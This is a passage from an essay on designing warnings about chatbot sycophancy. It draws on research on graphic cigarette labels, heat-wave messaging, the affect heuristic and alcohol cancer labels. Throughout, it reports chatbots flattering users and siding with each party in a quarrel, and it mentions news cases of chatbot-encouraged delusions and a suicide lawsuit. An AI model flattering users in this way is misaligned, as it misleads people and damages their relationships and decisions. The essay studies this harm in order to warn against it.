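Tobacco regulators have made the largest attempt to help people picture a harm. Canada put the first graphic warnings on cigarette packs in 2001 (Tobacco in Australia, *Evidence about effects of health warnings*). More than 120 countries require them (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*). Canada and Australia now also require warnings on each cigarette (Canadian Cancer Society, 2025).

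If smokers had been ignoring the danger because they couldn't picture it, pictures on the packs should make the harm seem more likely, which should lead them to smoke less. Two American trials tested parts of this prediction on packs that people were using. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) gave the main results of a four-week trial with 2,149 smokers. In the other trial, Strong and colleagues at the University of California San Diego sold repackaged cigarettes to daily smokers who were not ready to quit.

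| | Brewer and colleagues | Strong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 2,149 | 357 |
| Duration | 4 weeks | 3 months |
| Comparison | Pictures on front and back, or text on the side | Australian picture packs, ordinary US packs or blank packs |
| Feelings about the warning or product | More fear of the warning (2.4 against 1.8 out of 5) | Less enjoyment of cigarettes than with US packs (by 0.46 standard deviations) |
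| Sense of risk | Harm seemed no likelier (3.4 in both groups) | Slightly more thought about health effects |
| Moves towards quitting | 40% tried to quit, against 34% | More thoughts of quitting (by 0.55 standard deviations) |
| Actual smoking | 5.7% had quit for at least a week, against 3.8% | 5.5% had quit for 30 days, against 4.7% with US packs; no detectable difference |

In the larger trial, a quit attempt meant going a day or more without smoking in order to quit. For every hundred smokers, the pictures led to about six extra attempts and about two extra people stopping for a week. Both figures are self-reported. The picture warnings were larger and more prominent than the text, so their size and position may explain some of the effect. The volunteers may also have been keener to quit than most smokers.

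Strong and colleagues checked participants' reports of their smoking by measuring cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine, in saliva. Neither measure showed that the pictures had reduced smoking. Consumption fell by about two cigarettes a day in every group, perhaps because the researchers kept texting everyone questions about their smoking and their health. Participants also got around half of their cigarettes elsewhere, in ordinary packs.

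The second trial was too small to refute the first. With about 115 people in each group, an effect on quitting as large as the one Brewer and colleagues found would amount to two extra quitters. The San Diego trial does show that people can think about quitting considerably more often without smoking noticeably less.

Neither trial gives much support to the idea that pictures work by making the harm seem more likely. In the meta-analysis *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, pictures increased negative emotions and intentions to quit more than text did (*d* = 0.54 for both) but had practically no effect on the perceived likelihood of harm (*d* = 0.02). In the four-week trial, smokers' ratings of that likelihood started at 3.3 out of 5, so they had plenty of room to rise.

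In a later analysis of that trial, Brewer and colleagues found that the pictures worked by provoking an unpleasant reaction and keeping the message in people's minds. Changes in perceived risk explained none of the effect. Smokers whose packs had pictures talked about the warnings 1.8 times in the past week, compared with 1.2 times for the other smokers. They also made more effort to avoid looking at the warnings, and those who did so tried to quit more often, so looking away does not mean that a warning has failed.

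The cigarette trials are limited evidence about imaginability, because smokers had heard about lung cancer for decades before anyone showed them a picture of it. The trials tested the effect of a sharper image of a harm people already knew about, but Dana has no image of the harm to begin with.

Research on national policies suggests larger effects, but it is weaker evidence. Akter, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of population-level interventions to tackle smoking*, combined results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the share of people who experience it divided by the share who do not, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. For quit attempts in the four-week trial, it was:

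$$\frac{0.40/0.60}{0.34/0.66}\approx 1.29$$

Across 19 studies of health warnings, Akter and colleagues put the odds ratio for quit attempts at 1.54. From the same starting point of 34%, that would mean 44% of smokers trying to quit rather than 40%. For quitting itself, they found an odds ratio of 1.86, from six studies. But they pooled text warnings with pictures, their studies were observational or quasi-experimental, and they found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Tobacco in Australia also points out that governments tend to introduce new warnings alongside tax rises and media campaigns, which makes it hard to isolate the warnings' effect. The randomised trial is a better guide to what pictures can do, and it suggests an effect that is modest for each smoker but worthwhile across a country.

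### Whether vividness matters much

Some psychologists doubt that vividness makes messages more persuasive. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and found that vivid presentations were rarely more persuasive than dull ones. The cigarette pack research, which found no effect on perceived likelihood, fits their conclusion.

People also seem to overrate vivid messages when they can compare them with plain ones. In the studies pooled in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, people who saw both kinds rated pictures as far more motivating than text (*d* = 1.37). When separate groups each saw one kind, the difference was much smaller (*d* = 0.51). A committee comparing two draft labels may therefore overestimate how much more the picture will motivate a smoker, who sees only one label when buying a packet.

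Taylor and Thompson suggested that the effects were weak partly because people in a laboratory read whatever the experimenter gives them, so a vivid message cannot draw their attention away from anything else. Pictures on packs attracted considerably more attention than text (0.79). I therefore don't expect a picture to convince Dana that she is at risk, but it might get her to look at a banner she stopped noticing weeks ago.

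### What a picture of flattery could show

Tobacco in Australia's *What makes an effective health warning* recommends that tobacco warnings explain in concrete terms how the harm occurs, show illness as well as death, and convey what living with the disease would feel like. One recent Australian warning is that smokers could lose their voice.

This advice is hard for a designer to apply to sycophancy. A photograph of someone smiling at a phone shows only the pleasant part. A photograph of two sisters sitting apart shows a possible result, but viewers would have to guess the cause, and Dana would guess that the other sister had behaved badly. Much of the harm can't be photographed because it consists of things that don't happen, such as an apology nobody makes. The closest thing to a photograph of the damage may be the letters participants wrote in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, where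 fewer people apologised after a flattering reply. A label could print two such letters about the same quarrel side by side.

A warning could also show two phones, on which Dana and her sister each describe the quarrel to the same chatbot and it tells each of them that she was right. Anyone who has quarrelled can follow this, and it explains how the harm comes about without needing a catastrophe. It would show Dana that the chatbot's support is poor evidence that she was right, though not that she was wrong. Whether it would work better than a one-sentence warning is an open question.

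### When the only picture is a tragedy

People do already have a vivid image of harm from chatbots, and it comes from the news. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. Journalists have also described users who came to believe, over weeks of encouragement from a chatbot, that they had made world-changing discoveries. These cases deserve the coverage, but they may make it harder to warn ordinary users about ordinary flattery. The argument runs as follows:

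1. People judge the danger of chatbots by the harm that comes to mind most easily.
2. Because of the news, that harm is a suicide or a delusion.
3. Most users see little resemblance between themselves and the people in those stories.
4. They conclude, usually correctly, that nothing like that will happen to them.
5. They assume that a warning about chatbots is about that kind of harm.
6. They therefore ignore it, including when it concerns a smaller harm that could well happen to them.

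Some indirect evidence suggests that other people's risk can make one's own seem smaller. *Context and the Interpretation of Likelihood Information* (Windschitl, Martin and Flugstad, 2023) describes four experiments in which people read about invented diseases and judged how vulnerable a group such as women was. Participants compared the group's rate with that of a comparable group, such as men, so the same risk to women seemed smaller when the disease was more common in men. By the same logic, hearing that chatbots are dangerous for isolated teenagers could make a forty-year-old with a job and a family feel safer than hearing nothing. However, the participants read prevalence rates, which news stories rarely give.

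People also tend to think their own risk is below average, partly because they remember their own precautions and forget that others take them too. Dana, for example, knows she has friends and a sense of humour about her chatbot, but she may not consider that many people in the news stories had both.

The availability heuristic suggests that if a vivid case makes harm from chatbots easier to bring to mind, people could become more wary of chatbots in general, including their flattery. Smokers who saw extreme outcomes pictured on cigarette packs tried to quit more often. But those diseases result from a habit every smoker has, whereas most people who receive flattering advice about a quarrel are not on the way to a suicide or a delusion. Brewer and colleagues also chose images that avoided a criticism made in the tobacco industry's lawsuits, that some of the proposed warnings showed rare harms.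 The San Diego packs included a gangrenous foot and did not reduce smoking, but that trial differed in too many other ways to attribute the result to the choice of picture.

The least certain step is the assumption that people read a general warning as a warning about tragedies. Dana's banner says that the chatbot may agree with her when she is wrong, and it doesn't mention suicide. She may read it literally. No experiment seems to have tested this assumption, though one would be simple to run. Researchers could show some users a news story about a suicide, others a story about a friendship that soured, and others an unrelated story, then give them all the same banner and ask how likely the chatbot is to mislead them personally. If the argument is right, those who read about the suicide should feel safer than those who read the unrelated story.

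The tragic case does apply to a user in despair, and a warning that left it out would fail the person who most needs one. Tobacco regulators face a similar problem and use more than one image. Tobacco in Australia recommends rotating a set of images that covers many different harms and shows the same harm from the point of view of people of different ages. A set for chatbots could include both the suicide and the two phones, so that Dana would have at least one picture with someone like her in it.

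## Hazards that feel good

Dana could look at the picture of the two phones, understand it and still feel that her own chatbot is safe, because she likes it. It has given her months of decent recipes, and its replies comforted her on a bad evening. This is the affect heuristic, which psychologists have studied since the 1990s, mostly by asking people about technologies such as nuclear power. One pair of experiments tested how to warn people about a hazard they enjoy, hot weather in Britain.

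### One feeling, two judgments

Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that people who thought an activity was high in risk tended to think it low in benefit, and vice versa. This pattern was linked to how much they liked the activity overall. Among the things people actually use, however, risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all, because products that are both useless and dangerous rarely stay on the market.

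*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane et al., 2000) argues that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by how they feel about it. These good or bad feelings come from past experience and are available at once, while working out a proper answer takes effort and information. A person who feels good about something therefore concludes that it is both useful and safe, even if they know nothing about its safety.

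If surveyed, Dana would say her chatbot is very useful and would probably say it is not very likely to mislead her about her family, although its good recipes are no evidence about that. The banner above the chat is only one sentence, while her good feeling about the chatbot comes from hundreds of conversations.

A rival explanation is that people might weigh the risks against the benefits, without relying on feelings, and report the net result on both scales. Finucane and colleagues tried to separate the two accounts by putting people under time pressure, since weighing risks against benefits takes longer than consulting a feeling. They asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to chemical plants, and gave half the students only 5.2 seconds for each rating. The correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings averaged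 −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it.

The difference was in the predicted direction but only borderline significant (*p* = 0.05, one-tailed). It looked larger when the researchers compared students on each item, with average correlations of −0.37 and −0.12. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation went from 0.07 to −0.71, though single items are very noisy with fewer than 30 students in each group. Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005) later wrote in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* that the relationship "increased greatly" under time pressure, which is a stronger claim than this experiment can support.

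In the second, stronger experiment, 213 Oregon students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a paragraph about each that covered only its risks or only its benefits, and rated all three again. One paragraph described nuclear power's safety record and the federal inspectors at every plant, but didn't mention its benefits. Students who read it lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10 and raised their average rating of the benefits from 5.25 to 6.02.

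The paragraphs moved the rating they were about in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases and in the opposite direction in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They did not repeat the experiment on time pressure. The table shows how each kind of paragraph changed the rating it did not mention, on a ten-point scale.

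| What people read | Rating not mentioned | Prediction | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. The fourth failed because people who learned that a technology was not very useful did not come to think it was more dangerous.

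Dana's situation resembles the third row. Each useful answer shows her that the benefit is high, which may make the chatbot seem safer in matters where she has never checked it. The last row may explain why the familiar notice that a chatbot can make mistakes alarms people so little. If people take it to mean that the product is less useful than they thought, they have no reason to feel in danger.

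The replication supports the link between the two judgments better than it supports the explanation. As Efendic and colleagues point out, neither they nor the original researchers showed that feelings cause the link. People may instead hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". The link was stronger among people who were in a pleasant mood at the time, which suggests that mood matters. Dana reads her banner while the chatbot is cheering her up, which may be a poor time to judge the chatbot. But the researchers measured mood without trying to change it, so this result is a weak basis for predicting anything about her.

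Opinions about AI follow the same pattern. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people rated 71 statements about what AI does or will do, and they tended to see the more beneficial ones as less risky (a correlation of −0.52). Overall liking correlated at 0.90 with perceived benefit and −0.80 with perceived risk. Expertise doesn't seem to remove the pattern, because both academic AI experts and the public showed it in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). However, *Beyond Risk Reduction* cites a growing number of studies in which people saw AI as high in both benefit and risk. So liking a chatbot makes its dangers harder to see, but people can still see them.

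### Warning the British about hot weather

The 2003 heat wave caused about 2,000 excess deaths in England, mostly among older people, yet people there look forward to hot summers. According to *Factors associated with older adults' perception of health risks*, a review of the research, older people in several English studies considered themselves at low risk from heat because they enjoyed it. Enjoyment can't be the whole explanation, because few people enjoy cold weather, and older people's views of its risks were similar. *Health perceptions of adverse weather in older adults in England* describes a 2019/20 survey in which fewer than half of people over 65 thought hot weather was a risk to their own health, and fewer than half thought cold weather was.

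Bruine de Bruin, Lefevre and colleagues (2016), in *Promoting Protection Against a Threat That Evokes Positive Affect*, called heat a "pleasant hazard" and looked for a way to warn people about it. They started from two ideas. People judge risks by what comes to mind, so reminding them of very hot days might make heat seem more dangerous. People also judge risks by how they feel, so reminding them of unpleasant weather might do the same. The researchers suspected that in Britain neither reminder would work on its own.

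In October 2013, three months after an unusually hot July, researchers surveyed 1,497 people with an average age of 54. They asked one group to remember the highest temperature they had experienced that summer, a second group the most unpleasant temperature, and a third group the "most unpleasant highest" temperature. A control group was not asked to recall a temperature. Everyone then rated how often they would take each of ten precautions on very hot days the next summer, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The precautions included staying out of the midday sun, closing the curtains and avoiding too much alcohol.

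People asked to remember the highest temperature thought of lovely days. They rated the heat they remembered 0.79 points more pleasant, out of 5, than the third group did. People asked to remember the most unpleasant temperature thought of chilly days, on average 7.5 °C cooler than those the third group remembered. Only the third group, whose request combined the other two, reliably remembered heat they had disliked, and they reported the strongest intentions to protect themselves.

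The second experiment took place during a hot spell in July 2014. It included 789 people from the first experiment, who kept the same instructions, and 1,062 new ones. (The statistical tests imply about 2,300 participants, more than the two samples combined.) This time the control group also had to remember a temperature, but it could be any from the past two summers. The table shows how far each group's intentions fell short of those of the "most unpleasant highest" group, adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and education.

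| Request | What people remembered | October 2013 | July 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest temperature | Pleasant heat | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Most unpleasant temperature | Cooler weather, especially in the first experiment | −0.10 | −0.01 (a tie) |
| Control | Not asked in 2013; any temperature in 2014, typically a pleasant 25 °C | −0.29 | −0.18 |

In the first experiment, the combined request beat all the others. In the second, it beat the control and the "highest" request but only tied with the "most unpleasant" one. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues suggest that the weather made the difference. During a hot spell, people asked about unpleasant temperatures may think of heat unprompted, whereas in October they think of the cold.

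Much of the gain in the first experiment probably had little to do with unpleasant heat. People who remembered the highest temperature scored 0.19 points higher than people who had no request, about two-thirds of the advantage of the combined request. Just thinking about summer temperatures seems to have made people more careful. In the second experiment, which had a fairer control group, the advantage of the combined request was 0.18 points, or a *d* of about 0.3.

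Neither experiment measured what people did when it got hot. If the effect on behaviour is a little over half the effect on intentions, as in the experiments that Conner and Norman describe, a *d* of 0.3 for intentions would mean less than 0.2 for behaviour. Part of the effect may also be a change in how people filled in the questionnaire. Participants reported how often they had taken precautions in the recent heat, and the requests affected those answers too, even though, for anyone new to the study, that heat came before the request. The researchers take this as a sign of greater motivation. It could equally mean that people who have just remembered a miserable hot day describe themselves as more careful, both in the past and in the future.

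Ordinary heat warnings can change at least some of what people say they do. *The Effect of an Automated Phone Warning and Health Advisory System* reports a randomised trial with vulnerable people. During hot episodes, 81.4% of people who received automated calls took cool showers or baths, compared with 73.6% of the control group, and fewer went outside (62% against 70.3%). The calls didn't affect how often people used fans or air conditioning. Nobody seems to have tested whether reminding people how unpleasant heat feels would improve such calls. A cool shower is also pleasant on a hot day, and nothing Dana could do about her sister is as easy.

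### The same idea applied to a chatbot

The British experiments suggest that a warning about a pleasant hazard has to attach the bad feeling to the pleasant thing itself. A reminder of only the pleasant thing brings back the pleasure, and a bad feeling without a clear object becomes attached to something else. The table applies this to chatbots, but its prompts and predicted memories are untested.

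| Prompt | What people would probably remember |
|---|---|
| Think of the most supportive conversation you have had with a chatbot. | Being comforted |
| Think of your worst experience with a chatbot. | An invented fact, a refusal, a lecture |
| Think of a time when someone agreed with you, you acted on it, and you later wished they had argued. | Regret about having been agreed with |

The second prompt could do harm. People in Naveed and Fain's experiment gave their lowest ratings to the most accurate version of the chatbot, so their worst memory of a chatbot might well be of one that contradicted them. After that reminder, a flattering chatbot would seem like an improvement.

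The third prompt asks about "someone" because many people will have no suitable memory of a chatbot. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which highly sycophantic systems led people to rely on wrong advice, often without their noticing. Everyone in Britain has been too hot and knew it at the time, but a person who has followed flattering advice into a bad decision may still blame something else. A prompt that asked Dana only about chatbots could therefore reassure her, like the attempt to imagine an inflamed liver.

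A few examples would make the search easier. To help participants remember a real conflict, Cheng and colleagues showed them four common kinds and asked for something similar. A warning could include examples such as a friend who encouraged a bad purchase, a colleague who approved a weak plan, or a relative who took your side in a quarrel that you later regretted. Dana might remember the friend who agreed that a cheap flat with a damp wall was a bargain. She would then have to connect that friend with the chatbot, so the prompt should end with a statement that this chatbot also tends to agree with people. That connection is probably the weakest part of the design, because Dana would be remembering something that resembles the hazard, whereas the people in the heat experiments remembered the hazard itself.

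Timing would matter too. The combined request had its clearest advantage in October, when the discomfort of July had faded. For Dana, the equivalent moment is the evening when the chatbot is comforting her. After a bad phone call with her sister, she might think of the drawbacks of agreement on her own.

Wording can also make a number evoke more feeling. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists read another expert's estimate that a patient might become violent. When the estimate was "20 out of every 100" similar patients, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% when it was a 20% chance. The first wording made them picture violent people rather than one man who would probably do nothing. A chatbot label could likewise present the result of the experiment by Cheng and colleagues as a number of people, with 25 fewer in every 100 apologising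 or admitting fault in their letters after flattering advice than after critical advice.

A bad feeling doesn't help people much if they don't know what to do about it. The British already knew to drink water and stay in the shade. Dana's banner contains no comparable advice, and a prompt that only made her uneasy could spoil her evening without helping her sister.

### When liking is a good guide

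An obvious objection is that people are usually right to trust what they like. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, had 575 young Swedish adults rate 64 activities and found a correlation of −0.85 between average risk and average benefit. The correlation was the same when separate groups rated only the risks or only the benefits. The researchers attribute it to the affect heuristic, but much of it may simply reflect accurate judgments. When 41 students rated almost the same list, cocaine scored 6.2 out of 7 for risk and 1.6 for benefit, while reading scored 1.4 and 6.1. The affect heuristic isn't needed to explain those ratings. The experiments in which a paragraph about either risk or benefit changed ratings of the other are much better evidence that people make mistakes.

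Slovic and colleagues did much to establish the affect heuristic, and they also defend it. They point out that people used gut feeling to judge whether an animal was safe to approach or water safe to drink long before anyone calculated risks, and they doubt that anyone can reason well without some guidance from feelings. A feeling is a good guide when it comes from experience that included the bad outcomes. For example, people who have eaten spoiled fish dislike its smell. Dana's experience with her chatbot includes its recipes, some of which presumably failed, so her liking for it is some evidence about its cooking advice. It is very little evidence about the chatbot's judgment of her sister, because she has never attributed a bad outcome there to the chatbot. Her liking is also less independent than a taste for fresh fish, since companies adjust chatbots partly to suit what users like.

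Some of what she likes is good for her. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) describes AI sycophancy as increasing motivation to use the system in the short term but risking inflated confidence and dependence later. The case is stronger for emotional validation, because someone who is exhausted and ashamed may need to feel understood before they can think about apologising. And if ordinary chatbots improve most practical decisions, as the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann suggests, a warning that put people off chatbots altogether would deprive them of that help. Similarly, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues only wanted people in Britain to enjoy hot summers safely, which mostly means a hat, a drink and some shade at midday.

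Chatbots may even be easier to warn people about than heat in one respect. People enjoy the same sunshine that makes them ill, but the experiments by Rathje and colleagues suggest that what people enjoy about a chatbot is separable from what misleads them. A warning therefore doesn't have to spoil the comfort. In the trial of Dana's banner, people felt just as understood by a chatbot with a label as by one without, and that was no failure. The warning should make people uneasy about the chatbot's verdict. Dana can accept that anyone in her state would have needed the rest, and still feel uneasy when the same reply tells her that her sister was out of line.

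## Harms that arrive slowly, after much safe experience

Dana has talked to the chatbot hundreds of times, and nothing bad has happened that she could trace back to it. She would find it easier to stay uneasy about its verdicts if one of them visibly went wrong. People who burn themselves on a hot pan use a cloth the next time, but they can't learn that way from a harm they never notice, and many pleasant evenings with the chatbot can make it seem safer than it is.

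### Slow harm and rare harm

The cancer that alcohol can cause is a slow harm, since no drinker can trace it to a particular drink. A rare harm is sudden but doesn't happen on most occasions, such as being injured in a crash while not wearing a seat belt.

Rare hazards and slow ones both give people a long run of safe experience, but people learn more about their risk from that experience when the hazard is rare. A driver who has gone twenty years without a crash has learned something about the roads and his own driving, though perhaps less than he thinks. A drinker who has felt fine for twenty years has learned very little about his risk of cancer, because he would probably feel fine even if that risk were high. Chatbots may pose both kinds of hazard. The delusions in the news are rare. Ibrahim and colleagues found a small drop in satisfaction with other people after three weeks, which would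 be a slow harm if it kept growing.

### Reading about a risk and living with it

People can learn about a risk from a description, such as a label that states the odds, or from their own experience. In 2004 the psychologists Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev showed that the two can lead to opposite choices. Some students read the odds of a set of gambles. Others pressed two unmarked buttons as often as they liked to see the outcomes, and then chose between them. In one case, the choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had tried the buttons.

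Part of the explanation is that people don't try the buttons many times. Students typically pressed about 15 times, and someone who presses the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the big loss. People also tend to give extra weight to the most recent outcome, which usually isn't bad.

In 2006 Weber used this gap to explain why global warming worried so few people. They had read the statistics, but little in their own lives had frightened them yet, and she argued that fear moves people to act more than statistics do.

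### A warning after fifty safe choices

Dana has both a banner that describes the hazard and months of good experience. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact*, tested whether the order of warning and experience matters. Participants chose between two buttons 100 times. One button always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing $15. Half the participants read a warning that stated these odds before their first choice. The other half read it after their fiftieth, with a note that the odds had been the same all along.

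In the second experiment, the screen showed what both buttons would have paid each time, so by halfway everyone had the same information. People who had read the warning late still chose the risky button 80% of the time in the second half, compared with 53% of those who had read it early, although a perfectly rational person would have behaved the same way in either group. In a third experiment, the researchers postponed any loss until the end, and the figures were 71% and 46%.

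Habit explains some of this gap, because people tended to repeat their earlier choices. The researchers estimate that habit accounted for about 80% of the gap immediately after the late warning but only 10 to 30% over the whole second half. The rest seems to come from people giving more weight to a warning they receive before they have any experience.

In a fourth experiment, participants watched the outcomes for the first 50 rounds without making any choices, and the timing of the warning made no detectable difference. Even those who had read the warning at the start later chose the risky button 77% of the time. In a fifth, people read a full description of both buttons without trying either, and only about a quarter preferred the risky one. Where the early warning did change people's choices, it therefore seems to have brought them closer to what they would have wanted if fully informed.

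These experiments were small, with 46 to 67 participants each, and the risky button paid slightly more on average, so choosing it was not obviously a mistake. The hazard was also rare rather than slow to appear. But Barron and colleagues describe a similar pattern with a real drug. In 1995 American regulators added their strongest warning to cisapride, a stomach medicine. Use then fell by 17% among new patients but rose by 2% among existing ones. The existing patients may have been the people the drug helped most.

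Dana saw the banner after months of asking the chatbot for recipes, which this evidence suggests was late. Even a new user may feel experienced with chatbots after hearing about them for years. Conzola notes in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness* that people's sense of familiarity with a product is only loosely related to how much they have used it.

### Five hundred pleasant conversations

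Safe experience can mislead someone who reasons perfectly well. Suppose Dana starts out thinking it equally likely that her chatbot is harmless or that it damages her relationships. She assumes that if it did damage them, the damage would show in about 1 conversation in 100. She then has 500 pleasant conversations. A harmless chatbot would certainly produce that record, while a harmful one would produce it with a probability of 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 0.7%. Her odds become:

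$$\frac{P(\text{harmless})}{P(\text{harmful})}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{1}{0.99^{500}}\approx 152$$

Dana is now more than 99% sure that the chatbot is harmless. But if the harm never shows up as a distinct event, a harmful chatbot would also be certain to produce 500 pleasant conversations, so the second fraction is 1 and she should still be at 50%. Her arithmetic was correct, but she treated the absence of visible harm as evidence that the chatbot was safe.

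She might also think that if the chatbot is harmful, the harm is equally likely to be visible or silent. The table shows, for each assumption, how sure she should be that the chatbot is harmless.

| Pleasant conversations | Harm would show 1 time in 100 | Harm might be visible or silent | Harm would never show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 62% | 55% | 50% |
| 100 | 73% | 59% | 50% |
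| 500 | 99% | 67% | 50% |

The middle assumption is probably the most realistic, since the harm is sometimes noticeable, for instance when a friend remarks that Dana has become harder to argue with. Under this assumption, 500 conversations nearly rule out a visible harm but don't change how likely a silent harm is relative to no harm. Her confidence that the system is harmless can therefore never exceed two-thirds, however many more conversations she has.

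This suggests that the banner could warn Dana that her hundreds of good evenings are weak evidence of safety. At present, she can weigh its wording against those evenings. A sentence such as "If this were happening, you would probably not notice" would give her a reason to rely on them less. It is unknown whether users would accept such a warning, and some might find it sinister.

### One cigarette at a time

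Researchers have argued for decades about whether smokers understand the slow harm of smoking. The economist Kip Viscusi analysed a 1985 survey that asked Americans how many of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. The average answer was about 43, and the average among smokers was about 37. Viscusi put the true figure at 5 to 10. He argued that smokers overestimate the danger and smoke anyway because they enjoy it, which can be a rational choice.

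The psychologist Paul Slovic replied that smokers choose only the next cigarette, which they see as harmless, and not a lifetime of smoking. He found that many young smokers accepted that smoking for decades kills people but saw little or no risk in the first few years, and that most adult smokers said they would not start if they could live their lives again. He also objected that the survey's answers depended on its wording, because people gave much lower figures for lung cancer when the question also listed other causes of death.

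Both can be right about what smokers believe. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day for 40 years smokes 292,000 cigarettes. If 10 in 100 such smokers develop lung cancer, each cigarette adds, on average, a risk of about one in three million. A smoker can greatly overestimate the total risk and still be nearly correct that the next cigarette won't matter. The mistake is expecting to quit soon after it.

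If Viscusi is right, telling smokers more about the total risk should achieve little, and accurate figures might even encourage them to smoke. Slovic's view implies that a warning has to address the individual cigarette. In the trial, pictures on packs prompted more attempts to quit without making smokers think harm was more likely. That result fits Slovic's view somewhat better, since smokers saw the picture each time they reached for the pack.

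Dana also decides one conversation at a time, and each conversation is probably close to harmless. Viscusi's reply is harder to make in her case, because chatbot users have heard no figure for the total harm and so have none to exaggerate.

### Cancer warnings in a Yukon liquor store

Alcohol is a better test of what a new warning can do, because many drinkers don't know about its slow harm. Fewer than 25% of Canadians who drink know that alcohol can cause cancer, according to the University of Toronto's *Making cancer risks clear boosts public support for higher alcohol prices*.

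In November 2017 researchers began putting large yellow and red labels on bottles and cans in the only government liquor store in Whitehorse, Yukon, Canada. One label carried a warning that alcohol can cause cancer, including breast and colon cancer, and another gave the national guidelines for low-risk drinking. The new labels replaced a smaller pregnancy warning used since 1991. After a month, alcohol industry bodies complained that the labels were "defaming" their products, and the labelling stopped. It resumed in April 2018 with the guidelines, and later with labels showing how many standard drinks a container held, but the cancer warning never returned. Tim Stockwell, who co-led the project, accused the industry's lobbyists of trying to "keep consumers in the dark" (University of Victoria, 2020).

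Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Alcohol Warning Labels on Population Alcohol Consumption*, compared monthly alcohol sales in Whitehorse with earlier sales there and with sales in five rural parts of Yukon and the neighbouring Northwest Territories, which kept their old labels. The study covered the 28 months before the new labels first appeared and the 14 months after, and adjusted for season, income and demographics. While the project ran, sales per person in Whitehorse were 6.3% lower than expected, and sales in the comparison areas did not fall.

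| Period | Labels the store was adding | Change in sales per person |
|---|---|---|
| November to December 2017 | Cancer warning and drinking guidelines, for 30 days | −2.3% |
| January to March 2018 | None | −4.2% |
| April to July 2018 | Drinking guidelines, later also standard drinks | −11.4% |
| August to December 2018 | The old pregnancy warning | −11.9% |

(The paper's discussion puts the drop in the third period at about 7%, which doesn't match its own table.)

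Monthly sales of labelled products fell by about 2.9 standard drinks per person, while sales of the few products without new labels rose by less than a tenth of a drink. That rise was 6.9%, but these products made up only about 3% of sales. If the labels caused the fall, people mostly bought less alcohol rather than switching to products without a warning.

The largest fall came after the special labels had ended, which does not fit that interpretation well. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the effect accumulated and that heavy press coverage of the dispute with the industry spread the message. Something else may also have changed in Whitehorse in 2018. The study covered one town, could not control for tourism and was not randomised. US warnings introduced in 1989 had little visible effect on drinking there. The results are also weak evidence about cancer warnings in particular, because the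 cancer label was used for only a month and the sharpest falls came under labels that told people how much to drink and how to count it.

No later study seems to have repeated the test on sales. The closest is a survey of shoppers in Ireland, where some alcohol products already carry a cancer warning. About a third of shoppers noticed the new labels, and 25% of those said the labels led them to buy less alcohol or none on that trip (Newstalk's *1 in 4 Irish consumers put off buying alcohol*, 2026). That is about 8% of all shoppers surveyed. People already worried about their drinking may have been more likely to notice the labels.

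Ireland has passed a law that will make warnings about cancer and liver disease compulsory on alcohol, but has delayed it until 2028. In November 2026 the campaign group Alcohol Action Ireland said that moving the dispute to Brussels could freeze the law altogether (Vinetur's *Alcohol Action Ireland says industry report seeks to derail Irish warning labels*, 2026). In Britain, labels need to show only the volume, the strength and any common allergens, though the government has promised new standards, as Hughes (2026) explains in *Will mandatory alcohol labels make a difference?*

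Bruce-Gardyne (2026), writing for the drinks trade in *Alcohol cancer labels*, asks whether such warnings are meant to inform people or to scare them into drinking less. If drinkers have a right to know that alcohol causes cancer, a label that teaches them this succeeds even if they drink as much as before. The same defence could apply to a chatbot label, but only if it taught users something new about their own conversations.

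### Why a label might work on a slow harm

Slow harms are difficult to warn about, but they also make warnings more necessary. Drinkers can't learn from their own experience that alcohol is linked to cancer, so they may first hear of it from a label. People mostly know already that a hot pan will burn them, so a label on the pan adds little.

A label can also express a slow harm in units people can count. Nobody can feel how much one drink adds to their cancer risk, but the Whitehorse labels let people count their drinks and compare the total with a weekly limit of 10 for women or 15 for men. People could respond by buying one bottle fewer, without giving up alcohol or deciding that any particular glass was dangerous. This partly answers Slovic's objection, because each drink now adds to a total. People also saw the labels again with every purchase, so the message could build up over time,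 as the harm does.

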